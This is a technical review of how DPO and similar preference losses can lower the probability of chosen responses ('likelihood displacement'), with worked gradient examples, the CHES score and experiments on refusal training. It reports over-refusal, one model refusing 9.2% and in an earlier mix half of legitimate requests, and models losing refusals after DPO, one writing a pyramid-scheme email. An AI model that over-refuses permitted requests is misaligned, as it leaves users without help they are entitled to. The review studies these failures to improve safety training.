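| Action | Unembedding | Probability | Rate when training prefers "ask" to "warn, then delete" | Rate when training prefers "ask" to "delete at once" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | (1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
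| Warn, then delete | (2, 1) | 0.1 | −2.7 | +4.2 |
| Delete at once | (−1, −1) | 0.3 | +2.3 | −3.8 |

Training the model to prefer "ask" to "warn, then delete" moves the hidden vector in the direction (1, 0) − (2, 1) = (−1, −1). The dot product of this direction with each response's unembedding gives the rate at which that response's logit changes, which is −1 for "ask", −3 for "warn, then delete" and +2 for the third response. The average of these rates, weighted by probability, is −0.3. Subtracting this average from each rate gives the rates for the log probabilities in the table.

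The gap between the chosen and rejected actions grows at a rate of 2.0, so the loss falls. But asking, the safe action, becomes less likely, and deleting at once, the worst action, becomes more likely. If the hidden vector moves a tenth of the way along (−1, −1), the probability of asking drops from 0.60 to 0.55 and the probability of deleting at once rises from 0.30 to 0.37. If it moves half of the way, the probabilities are 0.30 for asking and 0.68 for deleting at once.

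The last column shows that leaving near misses out of the data also has a drawback. Training on a preference for "ask" over "delete at once" makes "ask" more likely, but the probability of the near miss, "warn, then delete", rises faster because its unembedding points in a similar direction to that of "ask". After a tenth of a step, the near miss's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15.

The effect also depends on how probable the near miss already is. Suppose the unembeddings stay the same, but the policy asks with probability 0.3, warns and then deletes with probability 0.5, and deletes at once with probability 0.2. Rejecting the near miss now raises the log probability of asking at a rate of 0.4, but the log probability of deleting at once still rises much faster, at a rate of 3.4.

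These results depend heavily on keeping the unembeddings fixed. The probabilities in the table imply a hidden vector of about (2.5, −4.3), whose squared length is 24.5. If the unembeddings learned at the same rate as the hidden vector, the ‖h‖² term would add 12.2 to the rate for asking, and the probability of asking would rise. For it to fall, the hidden vector would have to move more than 17 times as fast as the unembeddings. This is plausible because developers often fine-tune a model by training small added components inside the network while the output matrix stays frozen. The example shows only that the mechanism can work. Better evidence that it operates in real models comes from the one-token experiments by Razin and colleagues, in which the chosen token's probability collapsed.

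### Whole responses and the CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings and the output matrix play different roles than in the single-token case. Once two responses diverge, each has its own sequence of hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues treat these as separate parameters, so changing one has no direct effect on another. But every position in both responses uses the same output matrix, so training against the rejected response can change the matrix in ways that lower the chosen response's probability. In the single-token case, changes to the matrix could only raise the chosen token's probability.

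The model's error at each position is a vector with 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for every other token, minus the probabilities the model predicted. The update to W at that position is the error multiplied by the hidden embedding. A position in the rejected response therefore affects a position in the chosen response in proportion to the dot product of their hidden embeddings times a coefficient α, which is the dot product of their errors and lies between −2 and 2. When α is positive and the hidden embeddings are similar, pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one. In the same way, positions within the chosen response reinforce one another.

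Razin and colleagues computed these coefficients for three models and two datasets and found that most were positive. They then set all of them to 1, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES(y+, y−) = H+·H− − ‖H+‖²

The score is H+·H− − ‖H+‖², where H+ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H− is the same sum for the rejected response. The first term represents how much pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one. The second represents how much the chosen response reinforces itself, and subtracting it is the "centering". A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. Computing the score takes only one forward pass over the data and no training. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses generally changes the score.

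CHES loses information by setting every coefficient to 1. If the model predicts a token with near certainty, its error there is close to zero and so is α, but CHES counts that position in full. A tool call full of predictable punctuation could therefore get a score that depends little on the words that matter. CHES also leaves out the unembeddings. For two single-token responses to the same prompt, H+ and H− are the same vector, so the score is always 0, including for "No" against "Never" and for both pairs in the three-action example.

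Response length also distorts the CHES score. In current models, hidden embeddings mostly point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset, over 99% of the dot products between them were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. As an extreme case, suppose every hidden embedding in both responses is the same vector of length 1. With 10 chosen tokens and 30 rejected ones, CHES is 300 − 100 = 200. With 30 chosen and 10 rejected, it is 300 − 900 = −600. In agent data, where the safe action may be a brief question and the unsafe one a long script, the raw score could mostly measure length.

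The length-normalised version divides H+·H− by the product of the two lengths and ‖H+‖² by the square of the chosen response's length, so it compares average embeddings instead of sums. Both cases above then score 0. Normalising removes the distortion caused by length, but it also removes a real effect, because DPO sums log probabilities over all tokens and a longer rejected response therefore has a stronger effect on training.

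In tests on public preference datasets, the raw score correctly ranked groups of pairs by how much the likelihood of their chosen responses fell during training. Razin and colleagues used the normalised score to filter data for refusal training.

### What the analysis leaves out

The theory treats hidden embeddings as freely trainable, which leaves out the network that computes them. In a real model, the same layers compute the hidden embedding after "rm" and the one after "Which", so an update that changes one will usually change the other. The theory has no term for this effect once the responses have diverged. Similarity between hidden embeddings may be a fair proxy for it, which would help explain why CHES works on real models, but the theorems don't establish this. The theorems also describe a single moment in training, and the embeddings, probabilities and coefficients all change as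 training continues, so a score computed at the start may go out of date.

The theory also predicts that the chosen response will become less likely better than it predicts what will replace it. Razin and colleagues derive a rate for any other response z, which depends on how z's hidden embeddings align with those of the chosen and rejected responses. Each alignment again has a coefficient, and for an arbitrary z nobody knows whether these coefficients tend to be positive or negative. With single tokens, a developer could rank the whole vocabulary by W_z·(W+ − W−). There are far too many possible long responses to rank this way, and many of them are rewordings of one another. A high CHES score therefore indicates that a pair is likely to cause displacement, but not whether the displacement is benign. Razin and colleagues note that when only a few responses are acceptable, as in mathematics,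 almost any displacement is catastrophic. The same would apply to an agent at a step where asking is the only safe action.

Other pairs in the dataset can also lower the probability of a chosen response. For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that a second pair can do this to the first pair's chosen token in two situations, provided the two prompts' hidden embeddings have a positive dot product, as nearly all did in their data. One is a direct conflict, where the second pair rejects the token that the first pair prefers. A developer creates this conflict by teaching an agent to ask before deleting files but not to ask about trivial steps. The other arises when the second pair involves two unrelated tokens and the model, given the first prompt, assigns a higher probability to the second pair's chosen token than to its rejected one. Probability then tends to move towards the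 second pair's chosen token.

### What an anchor term does

An anchor term adds −λ log π(y+) to the loss, which rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely in absolute terms. Razin and colleagues show that this adds λ‖g+‖² to the rate at which log π(y+) changes. This addition is never negative, but whether it is large enough to keep log π(y+) from falling depends on λ.

In the three-action example, ‖g+‖² is 0.29 when only the hidden vector is trained. At the start of DPO with β = 0.1, the weight is 0.05, so the log probability of asking changes at a rate of 0.05 × −0.7 = −0.035. An anchor needs λ of at least 0.12 to stop this fall. When the chosen response is already very likely, ‖g+‖² is small and the anchor has little effect, although the effect usually grows as the response becomes less likely.

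The anchor also raises the probability of responses that resemble the chosen one. It increases the log probability of asking at a rate of 0.29λ, but that of "warn, then delete" at 0.99λ. With λ = 0.2, asking becomes more likely and deleting immediately becomes less likely, as intended, but the log probability of "warn, then delete" rises faster than that of asking. The anchor therefore reverses the displacement but defeats the pair's original purpose.

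### Weighting the two responses separately

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, turn this trade-off into a general condition. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who measured ranking accuracy.) For any loss that depends on the policy only through log π(y+) and log π(y−), each update has the form

d+ g+ − d− g−

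The model and the data determine the gradients g+ and g−. The loss determines only two numbers, the incentives d+ and d−, which set how strongly training pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down.

| Loss | d+ | d− | Ratio d+/d− at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−m) | βσ(−m) | 1 |
| SLiC, while the likelihood gap is below its threshold | 1 + λ | 1 | 1 + λ |
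| SimPO, which divides log probabilities by length | proportional to 1/length of y+ | proportional to 1/length of y− | length of y− / length of y+ |
| DIL-BCE, which comes from imitation learning | σ(−change in log π(y+)) | σ(change in log π(y−)) | 1 |

For DIL-BCE, the changes are relative to the reference model. When ρ is positive, which Chen and colleagues say is typical in fine-tuning, an update lowers the rejected response without lowering the chosen one if

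ρ × ‖g−‖/‖g+‖ ≤ d+/d− ≤ (1/ρ) × ‖g−‖/‖g+‖

They call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses become less likely below the band and more likely above it. The band shrinks to a single point as ρ approaches 1, so the loss has to balance the two gradients more exactly when they are more alike. Yuan and colleagues had already derived equivalent inequalities for margin-based losses. Chen and colleagues extend them to losses like DIL-BCE, which treat the two responses separately, and express them as a range that a developer can monitor during training.

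In the three-action example, ρ is 0.96 and the band runs from 3.41 to 3.73. DPO's ratio is always 1, far below this band. An anchor changes the ratio to 1 plus λ divided by the DPO weight, so with a weight of 0.05, λ has to be between about 0.121 and 0.136. Even a well-chosen λ may not stay suitable, because the DPO weight falls as the pair becomes better separated. If the weight halves and the gradients have not changed, λ = 0.13 gives a ratio of 6.2, and the rejected action's probability begins to rise.

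In DIL-BCE, the ratio d+/d− adjusts automatically during training. The ratio starts at 1, as in DPO, so DIL-BCE can also lower the chosen response's probability at first. If the rejected response's log probability then falls by 5 while the chosen one's stays the same, the ratio rises to about 75. If the rejected response's probability recovers, d− grows again. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that training may enter the band only after an initial period. They recommend aiming for the middle of the band, where d+/d− equals ‖g−‖/‖g+‖, and propose reward calibration, which rescales the two gradients during training to stay near it.

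The condition concerns only the two responses in the pair. With a ratio of 3.45, which is inside the band, the log probability of asking rises slightly and that of "warn, then delete" falls, as the condition guarantees. But the log probability of "delete at once" also rises, almost seven times as fast as that of asking.

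## Experiments that track probabilities during training

Several groups have tested these predictions by recording log probabilities while a model trains. They usually choose a set of texts in advance, pause training at regular intervals, and compute the probability the model assigns to each text. This step uses teacher forcing, in which the model computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it in the chosen text, without generating any text itself. A fall in a text's log probability therefore shows only that its exact wording has become less likely. To learn what the model would write instead, researchers have to examine other responses, and when responses are long they can check only a few candidates.

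### One prompt and one token

One-token answers avoid this problem, because the model computes a probability for every possible answer at once. In the experiment with "No" and "Never", Razin and colleagues took prompts from the Persona dataset. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch to give the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt.

| Model | Training preferred | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
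|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

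Each row is an average over ten runs with different prompts. The chosen token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. These are the largest falls at any point in training, so the probability may have partly recovered by the end.

Pairs with similar meanings did not consistently produce larger falls in the chosen token's probability. In Llama-3-8B, the fall was larger when the model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No" than when it learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". In Gemma-2B, the two falls were almost equal. Similarity mattered more for which tokens gained probability. When the chosen and rejected tokens were opposites, the gains went to other spellings of the chosen answer, but when they were close in meaning, some of the gains went to answers that contradicted the chosen one, as the analysis of unembeddings would suggest.

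Displacement occurred with one prompt and one-token outputs, and also in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning. It therefore does not require the conditions that earlier researchers had blamed, which were limited model capacity, many training examples, long outputs and the initial fine-tuning. It occurred with IPO as well as DPO. But the setting is extreme, because the model trains repeatedly on one pair and no other data constrain the probabilities of its other answers.

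### Which measure of similarity predicts the fall

To find out which pairs cause displacement in ordinary datasets, Razin and colleagues computed the CHES score of every pair in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, another public preference dataset. From these they formed five groups of 512 pairs: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a separate copy of the model on each group with DPO and measured the average change in the log probability of that group's chosen responses. For comparison, they also grouped pairs by edit distance and by the dot product between the last hidden embeddings of the two responses.

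On UltraFeedback, the CHES ranking matched the ranking by displacement exactly for every model. Chosen responses became much less likely in the highest-scoring groups and more likely in the lowest-scoring ones. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar. The other two measures barely predicted displacement. When the groups were based on them, chosen responses became more likely in nearly every group, and the few decreases were small.

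That last result suggests that most pairs did little harm at this scale, and that the damage came from a minority that CHES identifies. It is less clear which property of those pairs CHES detects. The rejected response was often longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. Neither rival measure was a simple difference in length, so we can't tell how well a token count alone would have predicted the damage. Both datasets record preferences about general quality, where the two responses differ in many ways. A harder test would pair a safe tool call with a near miss that differs only in one argument.

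### Where the probability goes in longer responses

Ren and Sutherland tracked a wider range of texts. They trained four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion). Each run used 5,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They chose 500 of these training pairs as probes and added other responses to each prompt, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of both the chosen and the rejected response, an answer to a different question, and random or scrambled words. They scored all the responses every 25 updates.

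During the initial supervised fine-tuning, the average log probability of the chosen response rose from about −130 to −90. During DPO, none of the tracked responses became more likely, even though the likelihood gap between chosen and rejected kept growing. The rejected response fell fastest, followed by its rephrasings, then the rephrasings of the chosen response, and finally the chosen response itself. One would expect this order if DPO's push on each response also affects similar text, but more weakly.

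The rephrasings also partly test whether the displacement was harmless. If the chosen response had only lost probability to other wordings of the same answer, some of those wordings should have become more likely, but the ones that Ren and Sutherland tracked did not. However, a couple of rephrasings cover very little of what a model could write, and ChatGPT may not rephrase an answer as the model would. During fine-tuning, training on one ChatGPT response strongly affected the others regardless of meaning, which suggests that the model responds to ChatGPT's style as well as its content.

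To find where the lost probability went, the researchers looked up the most likely next token at each position of the chosen response, whether or not it was the token used there. The summed log probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO, faster than the chosen response's log probability had risen during fine-tuning. For a 100-token response, that would raise the top token's typical probability from 0.32 to 0.53. The squeezing effect predicts this concentration. It also appeared in contexts taken from the chosen response, where the negative update acts mostly through shared parameters.

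The −63 does not correspond to the probability of any response, because the model never has to continue from its most likely tokens. The measurement shows that the model became more certain about its next token, but not that the resulting text was worse. The chosen response lost probability in the same contexts where the top tokens gained it, so the loss probably came from positions where the response departed from the model's most likely continuation. For an agent that habitually deletes files, the first word of a question to the user is such a position.

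Ren and Sutherland also found that longer fine-tuning before DPO made the falls in probability worse, which fits the prediction that the squeezing effect is stronger when the distribution is more concentrated. They did not sort the pairs by how likely the rejected response was, so the curves don't directly test whether unlikely rejected responses do more damage. The closest evidence is that their remedy, which makes rejected responses more likely before DPO begins, slowed the rise in the top tokens' probability.

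### The same measurements on other models

Mouiche and Bahi followed a similar procedure with Pythia-410M, training on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and measuring changes in log probability on held-out data. After DPO, the log probability of the chosen response fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected response by 26.35, while that of the model's top output rose by 5.85. The odds of the chosen response over the rejected one therefore rose by a factor of about 1.9 million, even though the chosen response typically became about 150,000 times less likely. The log probability of unrelated and scrambled text fell by 27.55, slightly more than that of the rejected responses, although no training pair included such text as a rejected response.

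The chosen response also fell under DPO in a sensitivity study in the same paper, but by only 4.84, although the model, dataset and stated training budget were the same. The size of the fall evidently depends on details of the run, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

It also varied greatly between models. The table gives changes in log probability on Anthropic-HH, and its last column gives the fall in DPO's weight βσ(−m) over the first 4,500 training examples.

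| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Likelihood gap | Fall in DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | +14.45 | 43.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 | +4.21 | 16.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | +0.82 | 3.7% |

LLaMA-7B appears to show almost no squeezing, and on UltraFeedback its chosen responses even gained 1.13, but the small gap between its chosen and rejected responses suggests that DPO had hardly changed the model. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that scale alone does not determine how much squeezing occurs, but they trained all the models at the same learning rate. A fairer comparison would train each model until its gap had grown by the same amount. Qwen1.5-7B's chosen response fell by 60% as much as its rejected one, compared with 45% for Pythia-410M, so the larger model does not look safer on this basis.

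DPO's weighting protects against easy negatives, but only gradually. Even with Pythia-410M, where the weight on pairs fell furthest of these three models, pairs kept more than half of their initial weight through most of the first epoch. On UltraFeedback, the weight on pairs fell by 63.0% with the same model.

The models in these studies have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much displacement occurs in the far larger models that companies deploy as agents.

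The chosen response's likelihood can also fall while behaviour improves. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO and similar methods have often improved instruction following, and infer that displacement may often be benign there. A general question usually has many good answers, whereas an agent may have only one safe action.

### What the rejected half contributes

A likelihood curve records the combined effect of raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the two. They took the responses that the fully trained model gave to held-out prompts and called them endpoints. At each saved checkpoint they then computed

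score = ∇L_end · ∇L_part

where L_end is the negative log likelihood of the endpoints and L_part is either the chosen or the rejected half of the DPO loss. A positive score means that a small update on that half moves the model towards the answers it will eventually give. When they compared the scores with the effect of actual updates, the two agreed almost perfectly.

Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B were trained on UltraFeedback. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen half produced most of the change in Pythia-2.8B's answers, and the rejected half had no clear effect. On helpfulness prompts from Anthropic-HH, which the models had not trained on, the chosen half moved both models towards their final answers early in training, while the rejected half pushed against that movement. Later in training, the two halves swapped roles.

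To test whether each half is useful even while it pushes against the final answers, Wang and colleagues removed it during that phase. In one test, they trained on the chosen half alone, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. In the other, they started from ordinary DPO checkpoints, at step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen, and continued with the rejected half alone. Both changes lowered the models' win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. GPT-5.5 judged these win rates by comparing each answer with one from the fine-tuned starting model.

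The first test is more informative for choosing negatives, because it suggests that the model learns something from rejected responses early in training that it does not learn from imitating the chosen ones. The second test leaves a loss that only lowers the probability of responses. Such training is known to be unstable, so a lower win rate is less surprising. Neither test separated high-probability rejected responses from low-probability ones, so the benefit may have come from only some of the pairs.

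Wang and colleagues also ran DPO on pairs that Qwen3-1.7B sampled during training. The halves swapped roles here too, between steps 120 and 150. This was a single run, but it suggests that on-policy data does not by itself change how the two halves interact.

### Nearly correct answers

On-policy data do not prevent displacement either. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. (They are not the Deng and colleagues who compared judged gaps with implicit margins.) In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers that of answers below it.

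One experiment used mathematics questions and three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model answered each question eight times, and the researchers kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they restored the original weights, made one GRPO update, and measured the average change in the log probability of the correct answers. They then repeated the update without the penalty on incorrect answers. Restoring the weights each time removes the influence of other questions, which remains in the longer training runs.

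With the penalty in place, the probability of the correct answers rose very little for many questions, and for DeepSeek-1.5B it fell for a substantial share of questions. Without the penalty, the gains on many of these questions were several times larger. The worst-affected questions that Deng and colleagues inspected had incorrect answers that were almost right, or that reached the right result in the wrong format. Another of their examples is a question about how many odd primes there are below 30. The incorrect answer lists the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it leaves out 29 and gives 8 instead of 9. Penalising the whole answer also penalises the correct steps it shares with the correct answer.

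They also tested a score that extends CHES to groups of answers and keeps the coefficients that CHES sets to 1. For DeepSeek-1.5B, they compared the ten highest-scoring of 57 questions with the ten whose correct answers gained the least likelihood. The two sets overlapped by 50%, against 17.5% expected by chance. For Qwen-Math-1.5B, with 47 questions, the overlap was 60%, against 21.3% expected by chance. A single-token version of the score flagged words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in the incorrect answers. Removing the penalty from high-scoring tokens improved the likelihood of the correct answers considerably more than removing it from the same number of random tokens.

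This is the clearest evidence in these studies that near misses cause displacement. The policy had produced the incorrect answers itself, so squeezing very unlikely outputs is not an obvious explanation. However, the result covers only a single update, so it gives little evidence of how the effect accumulates over a full run.

Removing every penalty did not solve the problem. For some questions on Qwen-Math-1.5B, the probability of correct answers rose less without the penalty than with it. After full training, the same model averaged 39.84% on five mathematics benchmarks without penalties and 41.14% with them. This 1.3-point difference is fragile because one benchmark has only 30 problems, so a single problem there accounts for about half of the difference. But it is in the same direction as the result of the early ablation by Wang and colleagues.

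### Randomly drawn wrong answers

There is less evidence about easy negatives. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (Tanna and Jindal, 2026), a study of clinical question answering, includes one small case. Tanna and Jindal trained models to write out the answers to multiple-choice medical exam questions instead of picking a letter. For DPO, the rejected response was one of the three wrong options, drawn at random. The table gives the share of 500 test questions on which each model's answer counted as an exact match.

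| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on correct answers | DPO with random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.565 | 0.775 | 0.630 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.405 | 0.570 | 0.640 |

DPO helped every model, but it helped the two that started out stronger much less than plain fine-tuning on the correct answers did. Tanna and Jindal argue that an arbitrary wrong answer carries little information for a model that already knows the subject, and more for one that doesn't. The training loss is compatible with this, falling to 0.066 for Phi-3-mini and 0.030 for Qwen2.5-7B around step 400 before rising again. With β = 0.1, a loss of 0.066 corresponds to odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one more than 400 billion times higher than in the reference model. The models had learned to separate the pairs almost completely, but they were still less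 accurate than with plain fine-tuning.

Other explanations are possible. Each DPO result comes from one run, and the learning rates for DPO and fine-tuning differed. The researchers did not record log probabilities, so displacement of the correct answers can't be ruled out. The negatives also may not be easy, since exam writers choose wrong options to look plausible. A test of the explanation would train the same models on the same questions, but with near misses as the rejected answers, such as a different drug from the right class. Tanna and Jindal did not make that comparison.

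## Experiments on training models to refuse harmful requests

Catastrophic displacement is easier to detect in refusal training than in general instruction following. A response to a harmful request can usually be classed as a refusal or as compliance, so researchers can count the refusals in a model's generated responses before and after training. In one such study, DPO made Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a small Gemma model much less safe. In another, it made the same Llama model and a newer Gemma model harder to attack. In a third, a Portuguese-language model still complied with harmful requests after DPO.

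### Pairs made of two refusals

Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Their prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests in 45 categories. They dropped 15 prompts that lacked suitable human-labelled responses, trained on 85% of the remaining 435, and kept the rest for testing.

The pairs were on-policy, with each model answering every prompt twice. A judge model developed for SORRY-Bench labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If the labels differed, the refusal became the chosen response. If they matched, the chosen response was the one that PairRM, a general-purpose reward model, ranked higher. The researchers then ran DPO for one pass over the data with β = 0.1.

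For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Before training, Gemma refused 80.5% of the training prompts and Llama 74.4%. If each model had been equally likely to refuse every prompt, both answers would have been refusals for about 65% of prompts with Gemma and 55% with Llama. The real share was higher, presumably because a model tends to refuse the same prompts each time.

Most pairs contained no information about whether to refuse. For example, one prompt asked for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Llama declined to write the email in the chosen response and declined to help with a pyramid scheme in the rejected one. Both responses ended with the same offer to help with something else, but after training, Llama wrote the email.

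Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the DPO loss improved. The drops on the test prompts were similar. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the drops. Using PairRM to break ties doesn't seem to be responsible either, since breaking them at random gave similar results.

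Razin and colleagues also trained each model only on pairs of two refusals, and separately only on pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases. The fall is more surprising with the refusal pairs, because every chosen response in them is safe, whereas training on the non-refusal pairs rewards harmful answers.

### Four versions of the training

The researchers compared the original training with three alternatives. The first added the anchor term described earlier, a supervised term in the loss, and they tuned its strength to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The second replaced the models' own answers with SORRY-Bench responses, which various models had written and humans had labelled, and paired a random refusal with a random non-refusal for each prompt. The third kept only the 5% of on-policy pairs (about 18) with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores,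 meaning those whose two responses the model represented least similarly.

| Training data and loss | Change in log probability of chosen responses, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on-policy pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell to 54.8% (Gemma) and 33.4% (Llama) |
| All on-policy pairs, with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
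| 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the supervised term |

The log probabilities are averages over three runs, and Llama's figure for all pairs varied a lot from run to run. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced DPO with IPO.

Displacement still occurred with filtering, as the chosen refusals became far less likely. But the models refused more often, so much of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. The supervised term made the chosen refusals more likely but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. A developer who ranked these two remedies by the log probability of the chosen responses would therefore have picked the less effective one.

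The human-labelled pairs complicate the advice to prefer on-policy data. They were off-policy but worked better than the full set of on-policy pairs, probably because every one of them contrasted a refusal with compliance. The researchers also trained on them at a fifth of the learning rate used for the other datasets, because they chose the highest rate that gave stable training for each dataset.

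The filtered data has a similar problem, because it gives the model fewer updates. With one pass and batches of 32 pairs, the full dataset gives about 12 updates, while the 18 filtered pairs fit into one. Razin and colleagues could keep up to 15% of the pairs with similar results, but refusal rates fell again beyond that. Since 15% is about 55 pairs, or two updates, the limit could partly reflect the amount of training instead of the quality of the pairs. Less training can't be the whole explanation, because it would leave the refusal rate near its starting value, and the filtered runs raised it. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would show how much of the benefit came from the selection.

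### Similar refusals and unsafe near misses

Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each, so the ranking mostly separated pairs by their labels. The filter may therefore have worked largely by removing pairs with matching labels, which a developer could do from the judge's labels without computing embeddings. More than 70% of the prompts had two refusals, and some of the rest had two non-refusals, so the 15% limit may also roughly match the share of pairs with a real safety difference.

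The experiment did not isolate near misses, such as a response that apologises, warns the user about the law and then gives the instructions anyway. Such a response may share much of its wording with a refusal, but it is unsafe. When both responses in a pair are refusals, the rejected half of the loss pushes down the probability of safe behaviour and teaches the model nothing useful. In a near-miss pair, it pushes down the probability of an unsafe response, and the tokens where the two responses differ reflect what the developer wants the model to learn.

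The gradient condition for displacement doesn't depend on labels, so near misses could still make the safe response less likely. But the SORRY-Bench result shows only that very similar pairs do damage when their difference is irrelevant to safety, not that near misses do more harm than good. The low scores of the refusal–compliance pairs don't show that near misses are harmless either. A developer who applied the same 5% filter to a dataset of near misses and blatant failures might well discard the near misses first and lose any benefit of training on them.

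### A high margin and no refusals

DPO can also fail without likelihood displacement. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe the safety training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. They tried DPO three times, twice on the first generation of the model and once on the second, and each time the model kept complying with harmful requests.

The first attempt used off-policy pairs from the harmful part of a public Portuguese dataset, and the third used third-party preference data, including about 28,400 pairs. The second attempt is the most informative, and the only one for which Menezes and colleagues give the training margin. It used on-policy pairs that set a good refusal against the harmful answer the model had given, and trained with β = 0.1. A first round of 24 steps barely changed the margin. After a second round of 153 steps at a higher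 learning rate, the implicit reward margin was 1.03 and nearly every training pair had a positive margin. However, the model refused none of 16 harmful requests that it had not trained on.

The training log shows that the average chosen response was not displaced. The implicit reward of the chosen responses, which is β times the change in their log probability, rose by 0.85. Since β was 0.1, the log probability of a typical refusal rose by 8.5, making it about 5,000 times more likely, while the rejected answer became about a sixth as likely as before.

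Menezes and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between scoring a fixed text and writing a new one. The margin is computed with teacher forcing, so it counts every token of the refusal. When the model writes freely, its first token largely determines whether it refuses, and the later tokens of the refusal matter only if the model has begun it. Suppose the probability of a refusal's first token rises from 0.001 to 0.01. That contributes 2.3 to the increase of 8.5, and later tokens can supply the rest, but the model would still begin with something else 99 times out of 100. If it always chose the most likely token, even a rise to 0.3 would not change its first token as long as a compliant opening had a probability of 0.6.

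The reference model's preferences are a second reason. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.03 means that training moved the log-likelihood gap by 10.3 in favour of refusing. If the reference model favoured compliance by more than that, the trained policy still ranks compliance first. Chen and colleagues measured this problem on general preference data.

The claim that behaviour did not change at all is slightly too strong. Zero refusals in 16 attempts is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

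Menezes and colleagues succeeded with supervised training, using 1,539 refusals mixed with helpful answers to sensitive questions and general instructions. Their second-generation model had refused between 1% and 3% of harmful requests before this training. Afterwards it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, but also 9.2% of 184 legitimate ones. An earlier mixture with a much smaller share of general data had led the model to refuse all 16 harmful requests in a small test, but also half of 34 legitimate ones, so a high refusal rate alone can make a model look better than it is. The supervised and DPO runs used different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

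### Suppressing harmful text and teaching refusal

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that the DPO loss is badly suited to refusal training because it suppresses harmful responses more than it reinforces refusals. They give two reasons. The weight on a pair shrinks once the refusal's probability has risen slightly relative to the harmful response's, so the refusal soon stops becoming more likely. The loss also ignores every response outside the pair, so some of those may gain probability while the refusal loses it.

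The imbalance arises when the margin grows mainly because the probability of the harmful response is falling. The shrinking weight can't explain the imbalance by itself, because it scales the gradient terms for both responses equally.

Their alternative, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), has two separate training terms. The first is supervised training on refusals, including refusals that follow the opening words of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to stop partway. The second lowers the probability of harmful responses relative to the reference model. A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens that are important for refusing, such as "cannot".

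Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It on response pairs for 400 harmful requests, 180 of them from SORRY-Bench. Each pair contrasted a refusal from the original model with a harmful answer from a copy they had fine-tuned to comply. They checked the pairs by hand. They also mixed in 400 ordinary instructions to preserve the models' general abilities, and trained for ten epochs with β = 0.5.

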